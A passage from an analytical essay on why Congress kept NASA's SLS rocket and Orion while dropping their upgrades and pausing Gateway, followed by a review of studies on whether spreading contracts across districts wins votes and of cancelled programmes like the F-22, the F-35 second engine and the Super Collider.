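In March Isaacman paused Gateway, the planned station where astronauts were to transfer from Orion to a lander, in favor of a base on the Moon's surface. The larger SLS was supposed to carry later parts of the station, including some from other countries, so cancelling the upgrades had already left those parts without their planned rocket. The space agencies of Canada and Japan had planned to contribute components, and foreign partners had to adjust quickly to the change. As with Turkey and the F-35, other countries' work on the program did not determine the American decision.

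The 2025 law gave Gateway a protection that the upper stage lacked. It defined the station as an "outpost in orbit around the Moon", which made it hard for NASA to spend the $2.6 billion on a base on the surface. That may be one reason NASA announced a pause rather than a cancellation. But in April it told Northrop Grumman to stop work on the station's living quarters, HALO (Habitation and Logistics Outpost). In November, the Congressional Research Service still listed moving Gateway's money to the base as a possible decision for Congress.

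### Four contracts, from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion

In June NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported on four systems that NASA was cancelling or trying to reuse. Their combined contract value had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion (*Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination*, 2026). The four were the new upper stage, the launcher, HALO and an adapter to connect the upper stage to Orion and hold extra cargo.

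| System and contractor | Original contract value | Value when work stopped | Original delivery date | Projected delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage (Boeing) | $962m | almost $2.0bn | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Mobile launcher (Bechtel) | $383m | almost $1.6bn | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| Adapter (Dynetics) | $131m | almost $353m | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| HALO (Northrop Grumman) | $1.3bn | $1.9bn | May 2025 | July 2031 |

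The last column is the inspector general's estimate of what would have happened if work had continued. HALO's original value and date come from a 2021 contract that followed earlier design work.

Boeing's latest estimate, from March 2026, put the cost of finishing the first upper stage at $2.9 billion, three times the original price. The inspector general projected $3.7 billion and a delay of about seven and a half years. The auditors made these projections by extrapolating from past trends in the contractors' cost and schedule reports, and they did not interview NASA officials. NASA agreed that all four systems had serious problems, but said the projections relied on outdated assumptions about how it would run Artemis.

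The low starting prices resemble Spinney's front-loading, though the memorandum gives more ordinary explanations. Bechtel underestimated how big and complicated the launcher would be. NASA had hired it before anyone had settled the design of the upper stage that the launcher had to serve. In 2018 NASA put the upper stage aside to concentrate on the first core stage, and by the end of 2019 it had spent 54 per cent of the original $962 million. It later changed the missions and kept the workforce on longer than planned. Most of the work was under contracts that reimbursed the firms' costs, so NASA paid for much of the growth. In 2025 it rated Boeing's work on the upper stage "unsatisfactory".

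Money already spent did not save these systems, even when little work remained. The inspector general expected the launcher to be ready for delivery in December 2026 at a total cost of about $2 billion, only about $400 million more than its contract value when work stopped. It would then have needed a year or two of testing. In the ten-district example, a half-finished programme was easier to defend because it would still bring its full benefit. Here, the new launcher had no benefit without the upper stage, since the old launcher could handle the smaller rocket.

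### The search for a commercial rocket

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and carried four astronauts around the Moon. About a week earlier, NASA had asked other companies what they could offer for later trips, and the White House soon repeated the call in its fiscal 2027 budget request. Pashankar found no firm end date for SLS and Orion in the request, but the Congressional Research Service describes the request as a proposal to replace SLS with commercial services after Artemis V, the last of the two extra flights in Cruz's 2025 law. If the Service is right, the White House had given up trying to end the rocket any earlier.

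The competitors had trouble too. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in May, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) reports that Isaacman wanted another rocket to launch the first of the company's landers. SpaceX was still test-flying Starship in the autumn. Even the Centaur V came from a grounded rocket, Vulcan, which had failed in February and was due to fly again in mid-November. On 23 October NASA described its plans for Artemis III in detail but gave no firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*).

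Congress continued to reject large cuts to NASA. The White House requested $18.8 billion for the agency for fiscal 2027, but House appropriators approved $24.4 billion in May and a Senate subcommittee proposed almost $24.9 billion in November, according to Marcia Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. The totals are again weak evidence about SLS, because the administration wanted more money for Artemis, $8.5 billion compared with $7.8 billion the year before, and the main disputes were over other work, especially science.

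By late November Congress had passed none of the year's regular spending bills, and a stopgap law was keeping NASA's funding at its 2026 level. The White House then asked for an extra $2 billion for Artemis in the next stopgap. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that the money would speed up production of spacesuits, thrusters, habitats and "SLS-related hardware". The administration had tried to end SLS eighteen months earlier. Congress had not decided on the request by 6 December, five days before the stopgap was due to expire.

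### Why the rocket survived and its parts did not

In 2025 and 2026 Congress protected SLS and Orion from the White House but let NASA drop the rocket's upgrades and pause the station. Jobs alone do not explain the difference, because the upper stage, launcher, adapter and station also employed people, and four large contractors had an interest in keeping those projects.

Jobs may still explain this if legislators cared about total employment rather than each contract. Ending SLS would have closed production lines, whereas cancelling the upgrades came with a promise of more rockets. A senator from a state that made core stages could accept the change without expecting layoffs there. On this view, suppliers protect their flow of work and care much less about which product it goes into. A programme's managers could then drop a failing part if they found the contractor other work. This would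 not help a firm like Bechtel, whose launcher had no place in the new plan.

The lack of a substitute fits the record better. NASA could replace Boeing's upper stage with the Centaur V, keep its old launcher and send astronauts to the Moon without stopping at Gateway, but it had no other rocket and capsule ready to take people there. Babin made this argument on the day Artemis II launched. "I think we need to use what we have," he told reporters, adding that a commercial alternative would be great once there was one. His comments suggest that he does not intend to protect local production forever, though he risks little by welcoming a competitor that does not yet exist.

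It explains the 2025 decision less well. The White House wanted to stop flying SLS only after Artemis III, then planned as the landing mission. That would have given SpaceX and Blue Origin a few years to prepare. Congress chose to pay for more flights before anyone knew whether a replacement would be ready. That choice could reflect caution, but it could also reflect a wish to protect jobs in Houston.

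Both sides could cite competition with China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA wants Artemis IV to get there first. The Senate committee presented its bill as a way to keep America ahead, an aim that fits both dropping complicated hardware to fly sooner and keeping the only rocket that works. But competition with China cannot easily explain why Congress in 2025 wanted two flights after the planned landing, when the race would presumably have been over. Those flights became important to the race only when NASA moved the landing to Artemis IV. If Congress had agreed to stop after three flights, NASA's present plan would have no SLS for the landing.

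Of the three explanations, the lack of a substitute best accounts for which pieces survived in 2026, but the jobs in Texas are hard to leave out of any account of 2025. If a commercial rocket carries a crew to the Moon and back at a much lower price, Congress's response will help show which of these two explanations is better. If Congress then stops buying SLS, it probably kept the rocket mainly because it lacked alternatives, but if it continues, the suppliers will be the better explanation. In the meantime, statistical studies of how members vote on NASA's budget can help because they cover many more decisions.

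Texas may also have less to lose from a switch to a commercial rocket than the lobbying suggests. SpaceX launches Starship from the southern tip of the state, so Cruz has voters who stand to gain from the switch as well as voters who stand to lose. A commercial replacement would also have its own suppliers and home-state senators.

### What the supplier network costs

Isaacman thinks the supplier network that helped SLS survive also makes it expensive. In February he said that the programme had "hundreds of subcontractors, tens of thousands of people", and that it was not the vehicle for flying to a Moon base a couple of times a year. In the prepared text of an October speech, published by Cowing (2026) in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he promised that NASA would not compromise its designs "to accommodate the lobby of suppliers". He also rejected programmes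 "too big to fail, too costly to succeed", built in the hope of making everyone happy.

The contractors did not address this in their replies. Boeing told Pashankar that it was proud to be a partner in Artemis. Tony Byers of Lockheed Martin said that Orion was the only crew vehicle proven in deep space and that the company would adapt it to fly more often. The lack of a proven alternative is a good reason to keep buying Orion for now, but it does not show whether a smaller group of suppliers could have built Orion for less.

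The slow launch rate that Isaacman complained about may be another reason for the price. To use invented numbers, suppose keeping the factories and workers ready costs $2 billion a year, and each rocket takes another $1 billion in parts and labour. Each launch would then cost $7 billion at one every three years, but $3 billion at one a year with the same suppliers. The inspector general's finding that keeping the workforce on raised the upper stage's cost fits this pattern. Flying more often might therefore reduce the cost per launch more than removing suppliers would.

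Commercial contracts might not be cheaper, either. NASA wants more fixed-price contracts, under which the company pays for its own overruns. It tried one with HALO in 2021. Three years later, citing the difficulty of running a development project that way, it switched to reimbursing Northrop Grumman's costs, and the contract's value rose from $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service adds that buying services commercially may not suit new technology or markets with few other customers, and NASA is one of the few customers for sending astronauts to the Moon.

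The White House's November request would fund a different way of relying less on suppliers, with NASA making more hardware itself. That could take work away from contractors in some districts. But NASA's own centres are in legislators' districts too, and two of the largest centres are in the districts of Babin and the chairman of the House space subcommittee.

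## What studies of votes and spending find

The histories of the F-35 and the moon programmes mix three claims: that legislators vote for work done in their districts, that agencies and firms place work to win those votes, and that widely spread programmes get more money as a result. Each can be true without the others. A contractor might spread its suppliers for political reasons without changing any votes, or choose them all on price and still gain the support of legislators in 40 states. Researchers have mostly tested the claims separately, and they have better evidence that local spending sways legislators than that agencies or firms place it for that purpose.

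### Do legislators vote for work done at home?

The 1998 House vote on local transport projects is one of the cleaner tests, because the amendment dealt with little except local spending. Members who voted to keep the projects had an average of $21 million in project money in their districts, compared with $5.7 million for those who voted to remove them. Knight controlled for tax burden, commuting times and local industry, and measured project money on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. He found that an increase of one standard deviation in project money, a measure of how much districts differ, made a member 16 percentage points more likely to support the projects.

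By a rough calculation from Knight's estimate, the first $1 million of projects adds about 34 percentage points to the chance of support, while the next $9 million adds fewer than six. If that is right, a programme's backers would win more support with many small contracts than with a few big ones. But the logarithmic scale produces much of this pattern, so the figures don't prove that small contracts work, though they are a reason to study them.

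House leaders may also have given projects to the districts that wanted roads most. Knight checked for this by comparing districts within the same state, and still found a link between votes and local spending. But members knew the amendment would fail, so some may have voted for show. Unlike a fighter part, a road also remains useful to the district after construction ends.

Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, tested whether House members from states with more NASA contract money per resident were more likely to vote for space bills. They used five votes, leaving out bills that passed almost unanimously. Three of the bills authorized NASA's budget, including the 2010 act that ordered the Space Launch System. The other two set rules for commercial launch companies.

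| Bill and year of House vote | Yes–no | Extra support per $10 of NASA contracts per resident | Votes the model predicted correctly | Votes correct if everyone is assumed to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget, 1991 | 361–36 | about 1 point, not statistically significant | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| NASA budget, 1999 | 259–168 | about 3 points | 86.6% | 60.7% |
| Commercial launch, 2004 | 269–120 | none | 83.2% | 69.2% |
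| NASA budget, 2010 | 304–118 | about 3 points | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Commercial launch, 2015 | 284–133 | none | 88.7% | 68.1% |

Contract money was associated with support for two of the bills that would provide more of it, but not with support for the launch bills, as local interest would predict. The effect is modest, since contracts averaged only $31 to $38 per resident. Party mattered far more in 1999, when Democrats were about 69 percentage points less likely to vote yes than otherwise similar Republicans. In 2010 party mattered much less, and the model predicted votes hardly better than guessing that everyone would vote yes.

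The contract figures are also crude because every member from a state gets the same number, whether their district includes the Johnson Space Center or is at the other end of Texas. When Machay and Steinberg instead used the space industry's share of a state's transport manufacturing jobs, members from states with a larger share were less likely to support the 1999 bill but more likely to support the 2010 one.

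Both studies suggest that the political benefit of a project is local. Knight found no detectable effect from projects in neighbouring districts. In 2010, members whose districts were next to one with a NASA centre were *less* likely to support the agency's bill, which Machay and Steinberg call an "envy effect". Few members are in that position, so the estimate is uncertain, but it gives a contractor no reason to expect one large plant to win over a whole region.

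A shift of a few percentage points can still decide a close vote. In 1981 the House voted 206 to 186 to keep funding the Clinch River reactor, according to the environmental group LCV's voting scorecard, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor (1981)*. If three percent of the members who voted had switched sides, about 12 votes would have changed, enough to reverse the result.

### Weapons, ideology and dependence

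Studies of defence votes have found less evidence that local interests matter. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* reports that most research on foreign and defence policy ranks ideology as the strongest influence on votes and finds local economic interests not very important. The article disputes this, partly because earlier researchers counted only what a district earned by supplying the military and ignored its economic stake in the policy's aims. A port that depends on foreign trade, for example, may benefit from a strong navy even if it builds no ships. This objection may support economic interest as an explanation of votes, but it provides little evidence for political insurance, which depends on the supply jobs that the earlier studies counted.

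In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (1991) analysed committee and floor behaviour and the histories of four programmes: the Trident submarine and the MX, Pershing II and anti-satellite missiles. He found that Congress had gained much more influence over nuclear weapons policy since the 1960s, and he rejected the conventional view that its interventions harm the national interest. That conclusion fits poorly with the idea that members care only about contracts in their districts. But local interest is probably less likely to shape members' positions on nuclear weapons than on other equipment. A member who has campaigned for arms control has a public position to defend, whatever her district makes, and she is unlikely to have one on a transport aircraft or a radar upgrade.

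Average effects may also hide a few districts where local work matters greatly. Rebecca Thorpe argues in *The American Warfare State* that places with few other industries depend more on defence money, which implies that researchers should measure dependence as well as dollars. A plant with 500 workers is one employer among thousands in Los Angeles but may be the largest in a rural district, and a study that counts only the contract's value misses this difference. However, a member from a dependent district might accept the loss of one product if the local plant had other work, as may have happened with the SLS upgrades.

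Legislators have reason to care about contracts only if voters reward them for the spending. Researchers had trouble finding this reward, perhaps because incumbents in danger of losing work hardest to secure money for their districts, so the districts that receive the most may have some of the weakest incumbents. Levitt and Snyder (1995), in *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes*, addressed this problem by using spending in other districts to isolate changes in a district's own spending that had little to do with the challenger's strength. They found that an extra $100 per resident won the incumbent as much as 2 per cent of the vote. Transfer payments, such as benefits, had no apparent effect.

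In a district of 570,000 people, about the average in 1990, $100 per resident comes to $57 million. At that rate, the $10 million order in James Fallows's example would add at most about a third of a percentage point to a member's vote, and splitting it between two districts would halve the gain in each. A single small order probably wins very few votes. A member may still defend it because the company's managers and workers will complain to her directly.

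### Do agencies and firms place work to win votes?

Legislators direct some money to their own districts. In the 1998 transport bill, districts with a member on the committee that wrote it received an average of $38.5 million in projects, compared with $13.9 million elsewhere. Knight estimated that the efficient amount was about $12 million per district for both groups.

Military contracts are different because the Pentagon and its contractors choose who gets them. Several researchers, including the political scientist Kenneth Mayer, have examined whether powerful members of Congress attract these contracts to their districts. Few found that committee seats or seniority mattered much. This is evidence against simple favouritism, but not necessarily against political insurance, which depends on the votes of ordinary members as well as chairmen.

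An agency that can't change where a contract goes may still be able to choose when to award it. *Electoral Cycles in Federal-Government Prime Contract Awards* (Mayer 1995) used the presidential elections of 1988 and 1992 to test whether agencies sped up awards in particular states before the vote. Comparing states matters because agencies also hurry to commit money before the fiscal year ends on 30 September, a few weeks before election day. But even a clear rush in the closest states would show only that officials time their announcements to win votes, since the same factories might have received the contracts after the election anyway.

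Campaign contributions may also win support for a programme. Knight cites the political scientists Robert Stein and Kenneth Bickers, who noticed that many federal programmes spend money in a minority of districts but pass with overwhelming majorities. They argue that the groups that benefit donate to the campaigns of many members of Congress. If so, contractors may not need a supplier in every district, and a study that looks only at geography could mistake the effect of donations for the effect of local suppliers.

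None of these studies directly observes a contractor choosing between two possible suppliers. Most political engineering would take place in such choices, so whether contractors choose suppliers for political reasons remains largely untested.

### Do widely spread programmes get more money?

To compare how widely programmes spread their money, Brueckner and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists often use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They square each state's percentage share of a programme's spending and add up the squares. If one state gets everything, the index is 100², or 10,000. If two states get half each, it is 50² + 50², or 5,000, and four equal shares give 2,500.

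The index depends on the amounts as well as the number of states. If one state gets 70 per cent and three others get 10 per cent each, the index is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 5,200. The four-state programme is therefore slightly more concentrated than one split equally between two states, though it would look more widely spread on a map of suppliers.

The data cover 2,627 federal grant programmes between 1983 and 2010. On average a programme reached about 27 states, counting the District of Columbia as one, but the average index was 2,309, roughly the value if four states shared the money equally. Brueckner and colleagues compared each programme with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between, say, cancer research and school lunches. When a programme's index was 1 per cent lower, its spending was on average 1.28 per cent higher. They also calculated an index from each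 county's share of the money within its state, as a rough guide to support in the House. A 1 per cent fall in that index was associated with 1.53 per cent more spending.

These effects are smaller after controlling for the number of states. Among programmes that reached the same number of states, a 1 per cent fall in the state index was associated with only 0.40 per cent more spending. For programmes in at least 26 states, the state index had no detectable link with spending, though the county index still did. If weapons and rockets follow the same pattern, a contractor with suppliers in 45 states has little to gain in the Senate from dividing work more evenly among those states, but it may gain in the House by reaching more places within them.

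Budget growth could also explain much of the result. A research programme whose budget doubles can fund applicants in more places, so its money would spread even if no senator cared where it went. Comparing a programme with itself over time does not rule out this explanation, because its budget and geographic reach can grow together.

The test also fits the theory less closely than it may seem. In the original model, a majority of districts has more than an equal share of the work, and concentrating more work in those districts makes the programme larger. In the data, the typical state has much less than an equal share, so Brueckner and colleagues tested the opposite prediction, that concentration makes a programme smaller. Their reasoning is sound, but a successful test supports a theory less when the theory can accommodate either result.

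The grant data also exclude purchases of weapons and rockets, because the government classified procurement by agency rather than by programme. They include Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which accounted for about $285 billion of the $670 billion spent on grants in 2010. Removing programmes that spread money roughly in line with population, as many benefit programmes do, changed the results very little. Even so, members of Congress may fight harder to keep a production line than a grant.

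### Six technology programmes

Case histories, unlike these statistics, can show when officials had good reason to stop a programme. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues compared six federal programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In her interview with Michaud, Cohen said that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though she also considered solar cells a technical success. She called the other four failures.

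Her criticism was that in these four cases the government did not change course when the technology failed to work, not that they had failed to make money. She thought a government could reasonably pay to find out whether a technology works but should change course if it doesn't, which is a better test than survival alone.

However, the comparison cannot show that subcontracts caused the delay. Officials also had reputations to protect, and some may have expected the technology to improve. To isolate the suppliers' effect, the six would need to include similar programmes that had gone equally wrong but had all their work in one place. National events could matter more than suppliers or officials' motives. Cohen said that when the price of oil fell, the government lost interest in alternative energy and its funding "dropped like a rock".

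### What subcontracts change

Most studies of defence spending assign a contract to the place where the main contractor works. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2026) show in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* that this can be misleading. They examined about 1.4 million defence subcontracts, using reports that the government has required since 2011. More than 70 per cent of the subcontract money crossed a state line, and about 90 per cent crossed a county line.

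One of their examples is an $88 million contract with Boeing in St Louis for parts of aircraft frames. Boeing paid about a quarter of the money to subcontractors. The ten largest were in eight states, from Washington to Mississippi, and none was in Missouri. A study that counted only main contracts would assign all $88 million to Missouri and show no stake for a Kansas representative with three of the subcontractors in her state. If she voted for the programme, the study might attribute her vote to ideology. Errors like this probably make local work look less important than it is. Knight's study of roads avoided this problem because a road's location is fixed.

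A long list of states can be just as misleading. Lockheed Martin subcontracted $216.9 million of a $2.2 billion missile contract to firms in seven states. One company in Camden, Arkansas, received $216.4 million of it, and firms in the other six states shared about $555,000. All seven states would look the same on a supplier map, but the concentration index for the subcontracts is about 9,950, almost as high as if Arkansas had received everything.

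Subcontract money also seems to create fewer local jobs. Park and colleagues estimate that over five years, main contracts worth 1 per cent of local earnings raised local employment by about 0.36 per cent. The same amount in subcontracts raised it by about 0.19 per cent, with no measurable effect in the first year. Relationships with subcontractors tend to be shorter and less certain, and much of the money goes to large manufacturers that can take on an order without hiring many people. A contractor that moves work from its own factory to suppliers may therefore reach more districts but give each legislator fewer jobs to defend per dollar.

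The reports also cover only first-tier suppliers, so if the Arkansas company bought its metal in Ohio, Ohio would not appear. The government does not require reports for the smallest subcontracts. The subcontract data begin in 2011, so researchers cannot use them to correct older studies of defence votes.

### Separating cause from effect

Districts that make weapons may differ from others in ways that also affect how their representatives vote. They may have more veterans, or a military base that predates the factory, and their voters may choose representatives who favour a large defence budget. Such a representative would support a new fighter even if the local plant closed. Comparing her with a representative from a district without defence work would then exaggerate the effect of the jobs.

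Threatened programmes create the opposite error. A company is more likely to publish a list of its suppliers when its aircraft faces cancellation, as Northrop did with the B-2. It may also direct new orders to the districts of undecided members of Congress. In either case, the programmes that seem most widely spread will include many of those in the most trouble, so spreading the work could look useless or even harmful when it had helped.

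Better evidence would come from changes in local work or its cost that were unrelated to how a member was likely to vote. Knight describes a study by the economists Alison DelRossi and Robert Inman of changes to the rules on how much local areas had to pay towards federal water projects. When the local price rose by 10 per cent, legislators asked for projects about 8 to 26 per cent smaller. Because the price changed for reasons outside the legislators' control, the study is stronger evidence that local costs affect what they ask for.

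Changes to district boundaries could provide a similar test for contracts. The Johnson Space Center was in Texas's 9th congressional district until 2005, then in the 22nd until 2012, and is now in the 36th, according to Machay and Steinberg. Its representative therefore changed even though the centre stayed in place. Researchers could compare how the same legislator voted before and after gaining or losing a plant in many such cases. They would have to exclude boundaries that politicians drew to keep a plant in a friendly district, and allow for workers who lived outside the district.

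The most useful study would combine these boundary changes with subcontract records from before a programme got into trouble, and would look at votes on that programme alone rather than on a whole defence bill. Such votes may be harder to find than the records, because Congress often settles a programme's budget in committee. The F-35, for which the supplier data would be most useful, has not faced a serious attempt at cancellation. Researchers would therefore have to pool many less famous programmes, including those that Congress ended.

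## Programmes that were cut although their work was widely spread

Unlike the F-35, Lockheed Martin's earlier stealth fighter, the F-22, faced a serious attempt to end it. Congress stopped buying it in 2009 even though it had suppliers in 44 states. Congress also ended a giant particle accelerator in 1993, a second engine for the F-35 in 2011 and many clean-energy tax credits in 2025. The accelerator and the engine depended on fewer places than the F-22 and the tax credits did, so they are weaker tests of political insurance.

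### The F-22: suppliers in 44 states, 40 votes in the Senate

The Air Force conceived the F-22 in the early 1980s to fight Soviet aircraft and originally planned to buy 750. The plan shrank to 648 in 1991, 339 in 1997 and about 183 by early 2005 (Gertler, 2009, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*). The programme had therefore lost three quarters of its planned aircraft before the best-known fight over it began. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and each F-22 cost about $351 million, including development.

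In 2009 Lockheed Martin estimated that the F-22 supported 95,000 jobs. It counted 8,800 at its own plants and at Boeing and Pratt & Whitney, and used its purchase orders to estimate another 16,200 at suppliers. It then multiplied these 25,000 direct jobs by 2.8 to get 70,000 indirect ones. The company's 2014 estimate for the F-35 had almost the same ratio of indirect to direct jobs, perhaps because it counted supplier jobs as indirect. For the F-22, Lockheed used a multiplier that high even though it had counted supplier jobs as direct, which makes Hartung's charge of exaggeration more plausible.

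The company's map showed about 1,040 suppliers. Seven states (California, Texas, Georgia, Connecticut, New Hampshire, Washington and Florida) had more than three quarters of the direct jobs. The other 37 averaged about 160 each.

President George W. Bush's administration wanted to stop at 183 F-22s but left the final decision to its successor. Robert Gates, defence secretary under both Bush and Obama, settled on 187 in April 2009. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added $1.75 billion for seven more, taking the money from military pay, maintenance and other accounts. Obama threatened to veto the whole defence bill if it kept that funding. On 21 July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Vote Against F-22 Funds a Win for Obama*. The House had already passed a bill with money for more F-22s, but the final law included none.

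The aircraft would have won 88 votes if every senator from a state with suppliers had voted for it. Hartung reports that 44 senators had signed letters asking the president to save it, so even some of them did not vote for it. Work in their home states seems to have influenced other senators. Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer of California and Patty Murray of Washington, all liberal Democrats, voted to keep buying it, while conservative Republicans such as Jim DeMint of South Carolina voted to stop.

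Some senators supported the F-22 without any jobs in their states to protect. Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said he knew of no worker in his state who depended on it. He argued that new civilian and military leaders too often ended programmes that were just maturing, so the country paid more for each weapon or for its replacement (Congressional Record, 2009). He cited the B-2 bomber, which cost more than $2 billion each because the Air Force bought only 21.

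Gates argued that the F-35 would replace the lost work. At his April 2009 press conference, transcribed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gates and Cartwright Q&A* (2009), he said that direct employment would fall from about 24,000 to 13,000 on the F-22 by fiscal 2011 and rise from 38,000 to 82,000 on the F-35. Lockheed Martin claimed only 32,500 direct F-35 jobs in 2014. Either Gates was using a much broader definition or the F-35 created far fewer jobs than he expected.

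Many of the new jobs would also have gone to different firms. The Air Force estimated that only about 11 per cent of the F-22's main suppliers also worked on the F-35. Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney worked on both, but even they faced a gap. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut told the Senate that Pratt & Whitney would build 67 fighter engines in 2010, 43 in 2011 and 41 in 2012. Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, replied that the Pentagon planned to order 30 F-35s in that year's budget, then 70, 109 and 119. Both sets of figures could be right, since engines arrive about two years after the government pays for them. The F-35 gave the largest contractors a reason to accept the decision, but it did not help workers who lost their jobs before those orders reached the factories.

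Obama's veto threat probably influenced the Senate's vote on the F-22 more than the promised jobs did. It forced senators to weigh seven aircraft against the risk of losing a $680 billion defence bill, and Levin's amendment let them return the money to soldiers' pay and maintenance. The timing also helped the F-22's opponents, because the multiyear contract for 20 aircraft a year covered only fiscal 2007 to 2009, so Congress could stop buying them without breaking it.

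### The F-35's second engine

Pratt & Whitney makes the F-35's engine, but from fiscal 1996 Congress required the Pentagon to develop an alternative. General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed one that would fit the same aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* presents the argument that two makers could compete on price every year and that a fault in one engine would not ground every F-35. But finishing the second engine would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, and the military would need two sets of spare parts. The Pentagon and a research institute that advises it concluded that competition would not save enough to repay the investment, while GAO concluded that it would.

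The Bush administration first tried to end the engine in its budget for fiscal 2007. Congress refused then and in each of the next three years. But on 16 February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to remove $450 million for it. The Fiscal Times' *House Kills F-35 Jet Engine Backed by Boehner* (2011) reports that the cut threatened about 800 jobs at a General Electric plant in Ohio, next to the district of John Boehner, the new Republican Speaker of the House. The Pentagon ended the contract in April. The two companies continued for some months with their own money, then gave up in December.

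Work on the F-35's second engine was in too few places to win many votes. Every voting member from Ohio and Indiana, where the companies would have built the engine, supported it, according to *House votes to kill F-35 second engine* (2011). That is good evidence that members vote for local work, but the two states had only 27 of the 435 House seats. Party explains little of the result, since 123 Democrats and 110 Republicans voted for the amendment to cut the engine.

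The F-35's supplier network may have weakened support in Congress for the second engine. An official in the F-35 programme office estimated that paying for that engine could mean buying 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years. A member whose district made wing parts, but not General Electric engines, therefore had a local reason to vote against it. Nobody has shown how many members reasoned this way.

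Two administrations had opposed the engine and failed to end it, so executive opposition alone cannot explain the defeat. The House had also changed. Republicans had just won a majority by promising to cut spending, and both sides lobbied the new members hardest, according to Government Executive's *House votes to cut alternate F-35 engine backed by speaker* (2011). Just over half of the new Republicans voted against the engine, which was easy to cut because the F-35 already had a working one.

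Even a patron as powerful as Boehner could not guarantee the engine's funding. Albert Thomas had controlled NASA's money through a small subcommittee. Boehner led the whole House, but by custom the Speaker seldom votes, and the engine's opponents were able to bring the question to a vote of the full House.

### The Super Collider and the space station

In June 1993 the House voted on two expensive science projects on consecutive days. The first was NASA's space station, which eventually became the International Space Station. The second was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in a tunnel under Texas. President Clinton supported both.

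The station survived by 216 votes to 215, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The Collider lost by 280 to 150, as the American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) records. At least 66 members must have voted for the station but not the Collider.

Handberg (2001), in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, attributes the space station's survival and the Collider's cancellation mainly to local interests. NASA had distributed the station's contracts widely, while members of Congress saw the Collider as a Texan project that offered little to other regions. A cap on yearly spending forced Congress to choose which projects to fund. On this account, the Collider lacked political insurance, so its cancellation does not show that such insurance fails.

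The scandal over the Collider's mismanagement may have made its second defeat larger, but it cannot explain the first. The House voted 232 to 181 to kill the project in 1992, a year before Energy Department investigators reported their findings. According to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*, the investigators found that the Collider's staff had spent public money freely on parties, alcohol and office decoration, including $56,000 on potted plants. The energy secretary dismissed the consortium running the project for failing to track its costs and schedule.

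The station's victory is weaker evidence for Handberg's argument than the Collider's defeat. The station survived by one vote, so anything that won over a single member was enough to save it, whether a contract at home, an interest in space or a telephone call from NASA. The narrow result also suggests that the contracts had won less support than NASA's allies thought. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had expected a margin of about 20. Lawmakers blamed the narrow margin on a rush to cut the budget and the arrival of 114 new members. A week later the station won its funding vote more comfortably. The American Institute of Physics mentions as possible reasons that NASA's administrator had spent eight hours telephoning members and that many members were absent.

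The Senate still supported the Collider, and in September 1993 it voted 57 to 42 to keep it. Negotiators from the two chambers had rescued the project after the House vote of 1992, and they tried again with a bill that included $640 million for it. This time the House rejected their bill and voted 282 to 143 to make its negotiators end the project, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). The negotiators did so two days later. The government had spent $2 billion and dug 14.7 miles of tunnel, but physicists could not use a partly built accelerator, and finishing it would have cost several times that amount.

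### Clean-energy credits in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or extended tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries and other clean energy. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. Companies then announced many factories and power plants, and by most counts 75 to 85 per cent of the investment was planned for districts with Republican representatives.

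Companies chose their own sites, so most of this was not political engineering in the strict sense. Many Republican districts had cheap land, strong wind or sunshine, and room for large factories. The law did offer larger credits in places that had lost coal or other fossil-fuel jobs. Whatever the motive, the projects gave many Republicans a local reason to defend a Democratic law.

Some Republicans in Congress defended the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, at least in letters. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal all the credits, warning that companies had already begun building because of them. In March 2025, 21 signed a similar letter. Four Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, Thom Tillis, John Curtis and Jerry Moran, wrote to their leader in April.

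President Trump had promised to end the credits, and Republicans needed savings to help pay for their tax cuts. They put the rollback of the credits and the tax cuts into one reconciliation bill, which Trump signed on 4 July 2025.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended it at the end of 2025 |
| Wind and solar power plants | Limited it to plants that began construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
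| Battery storage, geothermal and new nuclear plants | Kept the full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Factories making batteries and solar parts | Kept it into the early 2030s, with similar limits |
| Factories making wind turbine parts | Ended it after 2027 |

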